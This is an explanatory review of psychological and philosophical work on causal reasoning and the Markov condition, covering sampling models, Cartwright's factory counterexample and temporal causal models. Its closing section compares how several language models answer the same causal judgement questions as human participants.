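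2. Each new case differs from the one before in at most one variable. This is the "mutation".
3. The first case is a prototype state, because such states come to mind easily and fit the causal arrows.
4. People imagine only a small number of cases, perhaps a dozen.

The Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard statistical method for drawing samples, determines how people move from case to case. The reasoner picks one variable at random and considers changing it, which would turn the current case q into a new case q′. The probability of accepting the change is

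min(1, π(q′) / π(q)),

where π is the probability of a case under the network. The reasoner always accepts a change to a likelier case and sometimes accepts a change to a less likely one. If they reject the change, they count the current case again.

The rule needs only a ratio, and most of the factors in it cancel. Suppose someone has in mind a patient with the virus, a cough and a rash, and considers removing the cough. The only factor that changes is the one for the cough given the virus, which goes from .82 (cough) to .18 (no cough). They therefore accept with probability .18 / .82 = .22, without needing the probabilities of all eight combinations. The sampler also needs little memory. In one of Davis and Rehder's examples, a run of 12 cases visited on average only about five of the network's 32 possible combinations.

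### Two imagined patients

Suppose someone answering questions about the clinic imagines two patients, the shortest possible run. Half of the time, the first has the virus and both symptoms. The person then picks one of the three features, each with probability 1/3, and considers removing it. If they pick the cough or the rash, they remove it with probability .22. If they pick the virus, they remove it with probability .035, because very few patients have both symptoms without the virus. The second patient is therefore the same as the first in 84% of these runs.

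The rest of the time, the first patient has none of the three features. The person accepts adding a cough with probability .11, a rash with probability .11, and the virus with probability .017, so the second patient is the same as the first in 92% of runs.

The table shows the expected totals for 10,000 runs, which produce 20,000 imagined patients, next to the numbers among 20,000 real patients.

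| Virus | Cough | Rash | Imagined patients | Real patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | 9,210 | 4,034 |
| present | present | absent | 366 | 886 |
| present | absent | present | 366 | 886 |
| present | absent | absent | 29 | 194 |
| absent | present | present | 58 | 140 |
| absent | present | absent | 185 | 1,260 |
| absent | absent | present | 185 | 1,260 |
| absent | absent | absent | 9,601 | 11,340 |

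Among imagined patients with a rash but no virus, 58 of 243 (.24) have a cough, compared with 185 of 9,786 (.02) among those with neither rash nor virus. The correct probability is .10 in both cases. Davis and Rehder calculate their model's predictions from expected totals like these, though they assume that a person makes a single run for each question.

The bias shrinks as the run gets longer, because the Metropolis-Hastings rule eventually visits every combination as often as the network implies.

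| Imagined patients per run | Cough: no virus, rash | Cough: no virus, no rash | Cough: virus, rash | Cough: virus, no rash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .24 | .02 | .96 | .93 |
| 4 | .15 | .05 | .93 | .87 |
| 8 | .13 | .09 | .89 | .85 |
| 12 | .12 | .10 | .88 | .84 |
| 100 | .10 | .10 | .83 | .82 |
| Correct answer | .10 | .10 | .82 | .82 |

Short runs also weaken explaining away. For a feverish patient, the probability of the virus should be .78 without the bacterium and .34 with it. Runs of two imagined patients give .90 and .80, and runs of 12 give .79 and .45. The bacterium therefore lowers the probability by 10 or 34 points instead of 44. Too many of the imagined patients have both germs and a fever, because half of the runs begin with such a patient.

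### Fits to earlier experiments

Davis and Rehder compared the mutation sampler with the normative model on data from two kinds of experiment. In 19 experimental conditions, 690 participants had estimated probabilities in a network they had been taught. The mutation sampler had a better average score in all 19, and it fitted a majority of individuals better in 16. In another 25 conditions, 1,044 participants had judged whether an item with certain features belonged to an invented category, such as a type of star. The mutation sampler did better in 21 of these.

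The mutation sampler can also explain why Waldmann and Hagmayer's students expected more chimpanzees to have raised xanthan after a doctor raised their sonin than after a doctor lowered it, even when the two substances were related only through a common cause. Someone who removes the arrow into sonin but imagines only a few animals, starting with one whose levels are all raised or all normal, will still find that sonin and xanthan tend to go together. Davis and Rehder accept that the students may instead not have thought of an injection as completely overriding the animal's own level.

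They also fitted versions of the model without one or two of the principles, to see which ones matter. AIC scores can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Estimating probabilities | Judging categories | Interventions | Distributing coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation sampler | 5,304.7 | 26.9 | −3.2 | 853.9 |
| Can change many variables at once | 5,333.8 | 40.3 | 0.6 | 856.1 |
| Starts at a random case | 5,452.0 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 947.9 |
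| Both of these changes | 5,563.6 | 39.8 | 9.8 | 1,016.2 |
| Normative model | 5,506.6 | 37.9 | 11.7 | 899.3 |

The full model has the best score in every column. For probability estimates, starting from a prototype matters much more than changing one variable at a time. The Metropolis-Hastings rule itself has less support, because a different sampling method built on the same four principles fitted about as well.

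The last column comes from a new experiment that tried to observe people's imagined cases directly. Davis and Rehder taught 120 students a common-cause or a common-effect network, then had each student distribute 50 pennies among the eight combinations of values in the proportions they would expect. Students put too many pennies on the prototype states. In the common-effect network, the two causes were positively correlated in the students' distributions, although they should have been independent. In the common-cause network, the two effects were still positively correlated when the state of the cause was held fixed.

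The average score combines different results for the two networks. The mutation sampler fitted the common-effect distributions much better than the normative model did (793 against 993), but the normative model scored better for the common cause (805 against 914), because the sampler improved the fit too little to justify its extra parameter. The students could also see all eight combinations at once and did not have to think of cases one after another. Their coins are therefore good evidence that people overestimate prototype states, but weaker evidence that they do so because they imagine only a few cases.

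Davis and Rehder also argue that starting from a prototype is sensible. They generated 360,000 random networks of five variables with generative links and compared runs of eight cases that began at a prototype with runs that began at random. Starting at a prototype gave a more accurate picture for about 55% of the networks. It helped most when the network had many strong links, because the variables are then usually all present or all absent. Starting at random was better when the links were few but strong. The overall advantage is small, and whether it matters in practice depends on which networks people encounter.

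### Networks with inhibitory arrows

Davis and Rehder define a prototype state as one that fits the type of every arrow, whatever the arrow's direction or strength. Two variables joined by a generative arrow must match, and two joined by an inhibitory arrow must differ. If all the arrows are generative, a prototype state therefore has all variables present or all absent.

This explains why Markov violations changed sign in Rehder's experiments with inhibitory links. If the virus causes a cough and suppresses the appetite, the prototypes are an infected patient who coughs and isn't hungry, and an uninfected patient who doesn't cough and is hungry. Someone who starts from either will imagine too many patients who cough or are hungry but not both, so the violation is negative. If the virus instead suppresses both appetite and sleep, the prototypes are an infected patient with neither and an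 uninfected patient with both. Appetite and sleep match in both prototypes, so the violation is positive again, as Rehder found.

The violation is therefore negative when the number of inhibitory arrows between the two variables is odd, and positive when it is even. So a chain of three inhibitory arrows should produce a negative violation between its first and last variables, even though all its arrows are of one kind.

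Some networks have no prototype. In the two-route network that Rehder tested in 2025, one arrow into Z is inhibitory, so X should make Z present by one route and absent by the other. Each of the 16 combinations of values therefore conflicts with at least one arrow. Davis and Rehder had suggested that people would start from a random case when a network has no prototype, which should almost eliminate the violation. The violation fell from 9.6 points to 2.5, which fits that prediction.

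The model fits are weaker evidence than this prediction. When all the arrows were generative, a sampler that started from prototypes had an AIC of 166.0, against 168.0 for random starts and 170.0 for the normative model. With an inhibitory arrow, the AIC for random starts was only 0.3 lower than for prototype starts, and the normative model fit better than both. Rehder expected the normative model to fit best there, because a sampler without a biased start only approximates it and has an extra parameter. The prototype version could also avoid predicting a violation if its runs had more than 30 cases instead of about 16. Rehder prefers the simpler explanation that the students had no prototype to start from.

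The uncertainty model, in which people average the network they were taught with one that has no arrows, makes a different prediction for this network. Because the questions didn't mention Z, adding up the cases with and without it gives the same calculation as for the original clinic. If people put 60% trust in the taught network, the model predicts a violation of 11 points whether or not one of the arrows into Z is inhibitory.

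An inhibitory arrow might change how much people trust the network. But trust would have to rise to about 97% or fall to about 12% to shrink the 11 points to about a quarter of their size, as in Rehder's experiment. At 12%, people would almost ignore the virus, putting the probability of a cough at .52 with it and .43 without it. But Rehder's students did not ignore the causes. With random starts, the fitted strength of the generative links was .71 and .73 in the two versions with an inhibitory arrow, and .77 in the version without one. A rise to 97% is harder to rule out from these results, but it is not obvious why people would trust a network more when one of its routes works against the other.

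### Deadlines

If Markov violations occur because people stop sampling too early, they should be larger when people have less time. But Kolvoort and colleagues set deadlines of 6, 9 and 20 seconds, and these changed neither the violations nor explaining away. Davis and Rehder had suggested that the 14-second limit in Rehder's earlier study was too long to interrupt sampling. That explanation is less convincing for the 6-second limit, which did make people less accurate.

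Sampling might still be too fast for a six-second deadline to interrupt. In *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments*, Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen (2023) fitted a version of the sampler to the data from those experiments. The median run was 40 cases with the shortest deadline, 46 with the middle one and 50 with the longest. The medians rose with the deadline, as expected, but the data were about four times as probable if the deadline had no effect as if it had one.

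Runs this long would also make the effect of a deadline hard to detect. With the probabilities these participants had seen, imagining 40 cases instead of 50 should increase the violation by less than half a point. But this defence leaves most of the violation unexplained. After 40 cases, the prototype start produces a violation of only about 1.4 points, and people's violations are many times larger.

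### The spread of people's answers

The mutation sampler can account for average answers and still be wrong about individual ones. Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen simulated the original model 10,000 times on a question about a common cause with two effects. The cause is present, one effect is absent, and the correct probability of the other effect is 75%. The model estimates this probability from the imagined cases that match the known facts. If a run includes no matching cases, the estimate is 50%. If all the matching cases have the other effect, the estimate is 100%, and if none of them do, it is 0%.

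| Cases per run | No matching case (50%) | All have the effect (100%) | None has the effect (0%) | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 12 | 39% | 33% | 9% | 18% |
| 24 | 15% | 35% | 9% | 42% |
| 48 | 2% | 22% | 3% | 73% |

Davis and Rehder treated the answers of exactly 50% as evidence for the model, because people often give that answer too. But people rarely answer 0% or 100%, and most of their answers fall between 50% and the correct value, where the model predicts few. When Davis and Rehder showed that the model's answers resembled people's, they used runs of 36 cases, far longer than the average of about 13 they had found for this kind of task.

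The problem is that the model treats a handful of imagined cases as if they were the whole truth. After seeing one bottle break when a ball hits it, few people would be certain that the next will break. The Bayesian Mutation Sampler therefore adds a prior, a belief about likely answers that the person holds before imagining anything. If N₁ of the matching cases have the effect and N₀ do not, the answer is

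(N₁ + β) / (N₁ + N₀ + 2β).

With β = 0 this is the original model, and with β = 1 it is Laplace's rule of succession. A larger β pulls answers closer to 50%. The median fitted β was 1.45. At that value, a person who has imagined one matching case, in which the effect occurs, answers 63% instead of 100%. If nine of ten matching cases have the effect, they answer 81% instead of 90%.

The revised Bayesian model fitted all 43 participants better than the original, after a penalty for its extra parameter. Its predictions of average answers were off by 2.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the original. People with longer fitted runs were more accurate and took longer to answer, as expected if they were imagining more cases. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the original model, because the 2023 paper assumed that people had learned the causal strengths exactly, while Davis and Rehder had estimated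 them for each person. Davis and Rehder also multiplied the original model's answers by a scaling factor, which can produce answers above 100%. The revised model still did better when the original included this factor.

The prior also corrects an error in the original model's averages. With the probabilities that Rottman and Hastie's students saw, the model's expected answer is exactly .75 when the two known facts conflict, however many cases a person imagines. All of its violation comes from the question where the facts agree, with an expected answer of .84 after 6 cases and .79 after 12. The students, however, made most of their error when the facts conflicted, with answers of .59 and .65. A prior has the most effect on combinations that a person has seldom imagined, which are the conflicting ones. With 45 cases and β = 1.45, close to the median values, the expected answers are about .72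 when the facts agree and .66 when they conflict. More of the error then comes from conflicting facts, as it did for the students, although the violation is still too small.

In runs this long, though, the prior produces most of the violation. Someone with the same prior who started from a random case would answer about .71 and .66, so prototypes account for only about one of the six points. This makes the result from Rehder's network without prototypes harder to explain, because the prior would have the same effect there and most of the violation should have remained. That result favours short runs and a strong influence of prototypes, while the spread of people's answers favours long runs and a prior. It may matter that Rehder's students only read about the causes, while Kolvoort's participants also saw cases and might have started from one they remembered.

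It is also unclear whether the pull toward 50% comes from a belief about likely answers or from reluctance to choose an extreme number. Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen say their data cannot distinguish the two. They suggest testing this by changing people's expectations, for instance with examples that have extreme probabilities. If the pull comes from a belief, people's later answers should become more extreme.

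*Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* compares the Bayesian Mutation Sampler with four rival models, using 20 answers from each person to every type of question.

- People reason correctly but don't place the slider accurately.
- People reason correctly but sometimes misread whether a variable is present or absent.
- People reason correctly but use slightly different base rates and causal strengths each time.
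- People estimate each answer from a number of remembered or imagined cases, and are less consistent when few cases match the question.

Each model could also include some guesses of 50%. The Bayesian Mutation Sampler fitted 59% of the participants best, imprecise use of the slider fitted 28% best, and misreading fitted nobody best. The models predicted average answers about equally well, with errors of 5 or 6 points, so the sampler's advantage is in predicting how the answers were distributed. It was also the only model to predict Markov violations of about the right size. But at the group level it did best when it allowed a separate rate of guessing for each of the six types of question, so sampling alone does not account for all the answers at 50%.

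More than a quarter of these people may have reasoned correctly, apart from guesses and imprecise responses. The comparison did not include the uncertainty model. The version with varying strengths treats the arrows as certain and predicts no Markov violations.

### Order effects and quantum probability

A rival account from Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues uses the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum system. Ordinary probability theory treats an event as a set of possible cases, whereas the quantum account treats it as a region of an abstract space and calculates probabilities from the angles between regions. When people can't consider two variables together, the answer depends on which comes first, so the probability of a fever given "virus, then bacterium" can differ from the probability given "bacterium, then virus". Trueblood and colleagues found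 such order effects in 2017, with the latest fact having the most influence, and their model could also reproduce Markov violations and weak explaining away. No step in the mutation sampler depends on the order of the facts. Davis and Rehder object that researchers have applied the quantum account only to a common-effect network, and that it has no rule for which variables people can consider together. It therefore can't predict how answers about a common cause should differ from answers about a common effect.

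### What would have happened otherwise

The sampler has also had trouble with counterfactual questions, which ask how an event would have turned out if something had been different. Suppose a patient had the virus, inflamed airways and a cough. Would the patient have coughed if the airways had not been inflamed? In general, a patient without inflammation coughs with probability .1, because of dust or another background cause. But this patient did cough, which raises the probability that such a cause was present from .1 to .12.

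The leading model of such judgements, by Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp, uses a weighted average of the two figures. In 2026, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues tested whether limited sampling could explain where that average comes from. Their paper, *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, compared two new models with Lucas and Kemp's. One directly extends the mutation sampler. It generates cases as before, but starts from what actually happened instead of from a prototype. The other samples the background causes, starting from what the actual event implies about them and drifting back toward their usual probabilities as the run gets longer.

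The 47 students learned a network of four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and B and C each cause D. The students answered 23 ordinary questions about the network. They then saw five particular mice and judged what would have happened if a hormone had been absent or present, and how far one hormone was responsible for D. The researchers fitted each model to all 56 of each student's answers at once.

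The model that samples background causes did about as well as the leading model, and one or the other was the best fit for about 70% of the students. The direct extension was the best fit for only 10%, and overall it fitted barely better than a model that ignored what had happened to the mouse. None of the models reproduced the full range of the students' answers.

Limited sampling is therefore a plausible account of counterfactual judgement, but only if people sample background causes instead of whole cases. For ordinary questions, the successful version does no sampling and makes exactly the same predictions as the normative model, so it cannot explain the Markov violations and weak explaining away that the mutation sampler was built to explain.

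## Whether the Markov condition is the right standard

All the explanations so far, including those that excuse people's answers, take the Markov condition for granted. Some philosophers deny that causes have to screen off their effects from each other, and some psychologists doubt that the condition suits the problems people face. If they are right, someone who violates the condition may not be making a mistake, even if they accept every arrow in the causal graph.

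### The case for the condition

Part of the case is plain algebra. The clinic's factorisation is P(virus) × P(cough | virus) × P(rash | virus), and dividing it by P(virus) gives

P(cough, rash | virus) = P(cough | virus) × P(rash | virus).

Anyone who accepts the factorisation must therefore accept that the two symptoms are independent among infected patients. It is harder to explain why the probabilities of real causes and effects should factorise.

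The usual argument for the Markov condition assumes determinism. Suppose four facts, which statisticians call noise terms, settle an infected patient's symptoms: whether the virus succeeds in producing a cough, whether dust produces one, and the same two facts for the rash. The doctor gives a probability of .8 only because she can't observe these facts. The cough depends on two of them and the rash on the other two. So if the noise terms are independent of each other, a doctor who knows whether the patient has the virus can't use one symptom to predict the other. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, points out that this reasoning works whatever form the causal laws take and however strong the causes are. It does require that the arrows form no loop and that no common cause is missing from the network, such as a noise term that affects both symptoms.

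*Rabbit Hunting* (Glymour, 1999) challenges readers to build a system without feedback that breaks the Markov condition, using hammer and nails, light bulbs and batteries, or household chemicals. Glymour predicts that they will fail if they account for all the causes, but lists several ways to produce a false counterexample. One is to lump different values of a variable together. Suppose half of the clinic's infected patients have a heavy infection, which gives each symptom a probability of .95, and half have a light one, which gives .69. The average is still .82, but a doctor who records only "virus present" will find a cough in 84% of infected patients with a rash and 73% of those without. Another is to select the sample by the effects being studied. If infected people visit the clinic only when they have a rash or a cough, every infected patient without a rash will have a cough.

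The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward (1999) argue, in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, that nobody can give up the condition and still hold that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. They rely on modularity, the assumption that someone can change one part of a causal system without disturbing the rest. For example, a nurse who uses an irritant to give an infected patient a rash doesn't change the patient's chance of a cough. Among infected patients who never received the irritant, some have a rash and some don't, because of soap or other influences that act much as the irritant does. If the rash still predicted the cough among these patients, the correlation would have no source. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) argue that such "spontaneous correlations" conflict with what people widely expect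 of causes.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright disputes the argument. After her first comments, Hausman and Woodward (2004) conceded that their original version had gaps and restated the argument. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) replies that the proof is still invalid. She adds that its premise concerns which tests show a relation to be causal, not whether people can use causes to change effects. In *Modularity*, she also argues that causation can exist without modularity.

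Networks that obey the condition have nonetheless been useful. *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* describes a medical system whose task included interpreting the lumen, the channel inside a tubular organ. The system gave correct results in 39% of cases using logic alone and in over 90% with a Bayes net. This is good evidence that the condition is often close enough to the truth, but a network can predict well even if the condition is not exactly true.

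### A factory that pollutes whenever it works

Cartwright's best-known counterexample is an imaginary chemical factory. A city buys a chemical for its sewage plant from two suppliers, Clean/Green and Cheap-but-Dirty. Cheap-but-Dirty's process works on 80% of the days it runs, and whenever it works, it also emits a pollutant. The process is truly random, so nothing about the day determines in advance whether it will work.

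| On 100 days when Cheap-but-Dirty runs | Days in Cartwright's example | Days if the factory screened off its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and pollutant | 80 | 64 |
| Chemical only | 0 | 16 |
| Pollutant only | 0 | 16 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 |

An inspector who knows that the factory ran should put the probability of the pollutant at 1 if the chemical appeared and at 0 if it didn't. In an experiment, these correct answers would count as a Markov violation of 100 percentage points.

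In the story, the company defends itself with the Markov condition. It argues that if the factory caused both the chemical and the pollutant, they would be independent once the city knew which factory it had used. They are not independent, so the company concludes that the sewage plant must produce the pollutant when it uses the chemical. Anyone who relied on the condition here would blame the sewage plant for pollution that the factory caused.

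The example is also a problem for Hausman and Woodward. The city can prevent the pollution by closing the factory, and pouring the chemical into a tank by hand would not produce any pollution. So the city can manipulate the effects through their cause, although the cause does not screen them off from each other. In *The Dappled World*, Cartwright (1999) concludes that causes that act probabilistically do not generally satisfy the Markov condition, though it may suit many deterministic models.

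A virus could work like the factory, if a single chance event in each infected patient produced both symptoms or neither. The probabilities would match those of the shared-failure model when every failure comes from the cause. The only difference is that the doctor would have no hidden fact, such as immunity, to discover. Someone predicting a cough should give the same answers in both cases.

### Replies to the factory

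Most defenders of the condition reply that the example leaves out a variable. Gebharter and Retzlaff (2018), in *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation*, review several versions of this reply. Hausman and Woodward suggested that running the factory starts a reaction with probability .8, and that the reaction always yields both substances. A variable for whether the reaction started would then screen off the chemical from the pollutant. This is probably how a real factory would work. But Cartwright answers that the example contains no such step, and defenders can't insist on one without assuming that the condition is true.

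The missing variable might instead be a hidden common cause, such as an impurity in the raw materials. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz objects that a hidden cause should make the two substances correlated even when the factory is idle, unless its influence happens to cancel out exactly. A process like the factory's makes one effect informative about another only when the cause is present. But Rehder and Burnett's participants also let a shrimp's other features influence their judgements when the cause was absent, so Cartwright's example can't justify those answers.

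Glymour asks where this factory is, and answers "nowhere". In *Nancy Cartwright and Bayes Net Methods* (2007), he judges Cartwright's criticisms as a whole to be false or "at best fractionally true". Gebharter and Retzlaff reply that no scientific evidence rules out such causes, and they offer other examples for readers who dislike imaginary factories. In one, a rich uncle leaves four million dollars to a nephew and six million to a niece, and a coin toss decides whether anyone will carry out the will. After the uncle's death, learning that the niece has become rich makes it much more likely that the nephew has too. This is a poor counterexample because the coin toss is a common cause of both inheritances, and adding it to the network restores screening off.

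Pairs of entangled photons are a real counterexample to the Markov condition, because their measured properties match more closely than their common source could explain. In 1964 John Bell proved that if quantum theory is right, no possible state of the source could screen off these results from each other, and Alain Aspect's experiments in the early 1980s confirmed the theory's predictions. Papineau accepts that the argument for screening off fails without determinism, since undetermined effects could be coordinated even if all their causes were independent. But the quantum correlations appear only under carefully controlled conditions. Ordinarily, particles interact with many other objects first, and the outcomes are then independent, as they would be in a deterministic world.

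If Papineau is right, the Markov condition is safe to assume for fevers and economies. He and Cartwright agree that it is reliable where the underlying laws are deterministic and the noise terms are independent. They disagree about how much of the everyday world behaves as if both were true. The factory example is imaginary and the photons are a special case, so neither can settle this.

Other philosophers accept the example but change the theory. Schurz weakens the condition so that some causes, when present, need not screen off their effects from each other. Gebharter and Retzlaff keep the condition but add a dashed, two-headed arrow between the effects. It stands for a non-causal link, such as the law that the masses of a broken stone's pieces add up to the mass of the stone. Learning about one effect then gives information about the other, but changing one does not change the other. The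 added arrow gives the right answers for the factory, but it makes the condition much harder to test, because a theorist can draw one wherever a correlation remains.

For psychologists, the debate matters most when participants receive only a verbal description. For example, "Low interest rates cause small trade deficits and high retirement savings" leaves open whether the failure of one effect to occur is independent of the failure of the other. The experimenter assumes that it is, but a participant who assumes the opposite does not contradict the text.

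### Choosing the variables

Another objection, from Patricia Cheng and colleagues, is that a causal Bayes net begins with a fixed list of variables, while people have to decide for themselves which variables to use. *Causal invariance as a tacit aspiration* (Park, McGillivray and colleagues, 2021), which Cheng co-wrote, argues that people look for variables whose causal influence stays the same from one situation to another, a property it calls causal invariance.

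For example, someone may believe that fibre helps to prevent metabolic syndrome, and then find that whole fruit lowers blood sugar but juice with the same amount of fibre doesn't. Fibre's influence varies, which suggests looking for a better variable. That variable is fibre in intact cell walls, which slow the sugar's entry into the body. It explains the results for both fruit and juice, and predicts that apple sauce will be worse for blood sugar than whole apples.

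To notice such a signal, people need to know what they would see if each cause worked the same way alone and in combination. If two lamps each cast 1,000 lumens on an area, both together should cast 2,000. A total of 1,500 would show that the lamps affect each other. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the corresponding rule is noisy-OR. Park and colleagues argue that people know these rules by reason, not by summarizing how causes have usually combined.

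The rule for combining causes affects what people should conclude. Suppose a virus always causes fever, both alone and together with a bacterium. If fever is a yes-or-no event, the bacterium could have any strength w, because 1 − (1 − 1) × (1 − w) = 1 for every w. If the outcome is a temperature, and the two germs together raise it no more than the virus alone, the bacterium seems to add nothing. In one experiment, Park and colleagues kept the outcomes and the participants' background knowledge the same, and varied only whether people took the outcome to be a quantity or a yes-or-no event. People's judgements followed the rule that fitted their interpretation.

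Park and colleagues say this resolves the apparent contradiction that people estimate causal strengths well but violate the Markov condition even in networks of three variables. In their view, causal Bayes nets solve the problem of a computer that is given its variables, while people have to find useful variables. The two skills are certainly separable. Cartwright's factory could produce its chemical 80% of the time in every city, and so be perfectly invariant, without screening off its effects from each other.

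This explains why someone might not treat an experimenter's three variables as final, but it explains little about the answers people give. It doesn't predict that errors change direction when one of the links is inhibitory, or that they nearly vanish in Rehder's two-route network. It also makes weak explaining away harder to understand, because people who use noisy-OR to learn causal strengths should explain away when they reason from effects to causes.

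### Delay and feedback

Causal Bayes nets also represent almost nothing about time beyond causes coming before effects, so they leave out how long an effect takes to appear. Bramley and colleagues point out that an experimenter using this format must therefore set the variables without regard to their current states, wait until every effect has appeared, and then measure everything at once.

If a causal net leaves out delays, someone who reasons perfectly can violate its Markov condition. Suppose the clinic's virus takes a week to produce symptoms, and 90% of the patients who test positive today already had it a week ago. These patients have each symptom independently with probability .82, and the newly infected have each with probability .1. Among all patients who test positive, the probability of a cough is then .81 with a rash and .56 without one, because a rash is evidence of when the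 infection began. A participant who is told only that the virus is "present" may reasonably wonder how long the patient has had it.

Feedback causes another problem, since the factorisation requires that the arrows form no loops. Bramley and colleagues give the example of locusts, which multiply when grass is plentiful, eat it, and then die off until the grass recovers. People often report such loops when experimenters allow it. Theorists have extended Bayes nets to loops, but usually by dividing time into equal steps or by describing only the state the system settles into. Glymour showed that the ordinary Markov condition fails for linear systems with feedback, while Peter Spirtes proved that d-separation still holds for them.

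Trends over time can produce correlations without any causal link. Papineau discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of water levels in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen since 1800. Each can be used to predict the other well, though neither causes the other and they need not share a cause.

Bramley and colleagues describe a standard that includes time. Each arrow comes with a probability distribution for the delay between cause and effect, usually a gamma distribution with mean μ and shape α:

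p(t) = (α/μ)^α × t^(α−1) × e^(−αt/μ) / Γ(α).

Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger α means a more reliable delay. When α is 1, the expected wait is the same however much time has already passed, which suits events that occur on their own. An ideal learner compares networks by how well each accounts for the observed times, and favours those that need fewer separate delays.

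Suppose a doctor infects a volunteer, whose airways become inflamed after four days and who starts coughing on the fifth. An ordinary Bayes net records only that infection, inflammation and cough all occurred, which fits a chain and a common cause about equally well. Suppose also that the virus usually takes two days to inflame the airways. In the chain, inflammation leads to a cough after about one day (α = 25). In the common cause, the virus leads to a cough after about three days (α = 9), regardless of when the inflammation begins. The volunteer's timings are about 34 times as probable under the chain as under the common cause. The time-based standard still involves screening off, but applies it to the times of events. In a chain, once the doctor knows when the inflammation began, the date of infection doesn't help predict when the cough will start.

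People do fairly well by this standard. In experiments that Bramley and colleagues review, participants watched short clips of devices whose parts switched on one after another, and judged how the parts were connected. They ruled out structures that could not have produced the observed orders, and judged those that implied regular delays more probable. They also preferred a chain when a late middle event went with a late final event. In a study by Lagnado and Sloman, participants watched a virus spread between computers and trusted the order in which infections appeared, even when the pattern of which computers were infected supported a different network.

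This may help to explain why people draw an extra arrow from the first variable of a chain to the last. When every light comes on at once, they have no sign that one effect caused another. However, a preference for timing can't explain errors about economies described in words, because participants saw no events.

### What a failed test could mean

When a participant fails a test of screening off, an experimenter could conclude that the participant reasons badly, has a different network in mind, or understands the system in a way that makes the condition inapplicable. A single pair of estimates can't distinguish these explanations, but a question about intervention would help. The experimenter could ask how likely a cough is in infected patients who were found with or without a rash, and then in infected patients in whom a nurse produced or prevented one. The table gives the difference between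 the two estimates, in percentage points.

| What the participant believes or does | Rash found or not found | Rash produced or prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the taught network and reasons correctly | 0 | 0 |
| Thinks 5% of infected patients are immune | 18 | 0 |
| Has only 60% trust in the taught network | 11 | 0 |
| Thinks one chance event yields both symptoms or neither | 88 | 0 |
| Thinks the rash also causes coughs, with strength .4 | 7 | 7 |
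| Imagines a few cases, starting from a prototype | Above 0 | Above 0 |

If the difference disappears when the nurse intervenes, the participant probably treats the rash as evidence about something else, which is sensible. If it remains, the participant either believes in a direct link, which the experimenter can ask about, or is making a mistake. Waldmann and Hagmayer's question about chimpanzees was close to this test. Their students' answers fitted the last row, but they didn't know the state of the common cause, and some had an unusual idea of what the injection did.

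The intervention question doesn't distinguish someone who suspects immunity from someone who thinks the virus works like Cartwright's factory, because the two could agree on every probability and both be reasoning correctly. To test whether time since infection explains the violation, an experimenter could tell participants that every patient caught the virus long enough ago for symptoms to appear. If the violation then shrinks, the original question left out information that affected their judgements.

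Participants who saw enough cases could tell whether the condition applies, because the cases would show whether the two symptoms are independent among infected patients. But a participant would have to see about 220 infected patients, or some 720 patients in all, before the evidence would typically favour the clinic's network by 20 to 1 over one in which 5% of infected patients are immune. Rottman and Hastie's students saw 32 cases. Someone who had seen and remembered 720, and still let the rash change the estimate, could no longer justify this by supposing that 5% of infected patients are immune.

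## The same test applied to language models

Testing language models on the same questions can help show why participants fail these tests. Since 2025, Hanna Dettki, Bob Rehder and others have given questions from Rehder and Waldmann's 2017 study to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the wording alone produces the errors, or if models absorb them from the mostly human writing they are trained on, the models should make them too. Some older and smaller models do, but most of the newer ones don't.

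### Eleven questions

The human answers come from the 48 New York University students who read a description of a common-effect network without seeing any example cases. In one story, high urbanisation causes high socio-economic mobility, and so does low interest in religion. The students then answered eleven kinds of question. Three were about how likely the effect is with neither cause, one or both. Two were about how likely one cause is when the other is present or absent and the effect is not mentioned. Six were about how likely one cause is when the effect is present or absent and the other cause is present, absent or not mentioned.

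The models received the story, the facts and a single question in one message, and had to reply with a number from 0 to 100. Unlike the models, the students also had a diagram and answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have kept some of their answers near the middle.

Nobody told the students or the models how strong the causes were, so most of the questions have no single correct numerical answer. The answers can still be checked against the Markov condition and the direction of explaining away, because neither depends on those strengths.

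### Four early models

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini Pro. They measured how closely each model's answers followed the students' answers and the predictions of the causal Bayes net that fitted those answers best.

| | Correlation with students | Correlation with own best-fitting network | Explaining away | One cause, when the other is present |
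|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | | .78 | Weak | Likelier |
| Claude 3 Opus | .63 | .89 | Stronger than students | Almost unchanged |
| GPT-4o | .63 | .88 | Strongest | Slightly less likely |
| GPT-3.5 | .46 | .73 | Reversed | Likelier, by more than for students |
| Gemini Pro | .37 | .67 | Reversed | Likelier, by more than for students |

Claude and GPT-4o were therefore closer to the normative model than the students were, and the other two language models were further from it. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, because the researchers fitted a network to each student separately, and one person's mistakes with the slider lower the correlation.

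The models also seem to have used what they had learned about economies, weather and societies. Their fitted networks often gave the two causes quite different strengths, while the students' networks gave them nearly the same.

Dettki and colleagues then fitted the mutation sampler, a model in which people answer by imagining a few cases. It improved the fit for the students and for every language model except GPT-4o, though only slightly for Claude. The estimated number of cases was about two for GPT-3.5 and four for the students. Nothing suggests that GPT-3.5 answers by imagining cases one after another. If the sampler fits its answers anyway, a good fit to people's answers is only modest evidence that people sample.

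### More than twenty models

*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* extended the test to more than 20 models. Some of them can do more or less reasoning before they answer, which gave 30 settings in total. The paper fitted the noisy-OR rule with a background rate, which it calls a leak. The models explained away in 27 of the 30 settings, and in 24 they did so more strongly than the students. Eight models violated the Markov condition when they had to answer immediately.

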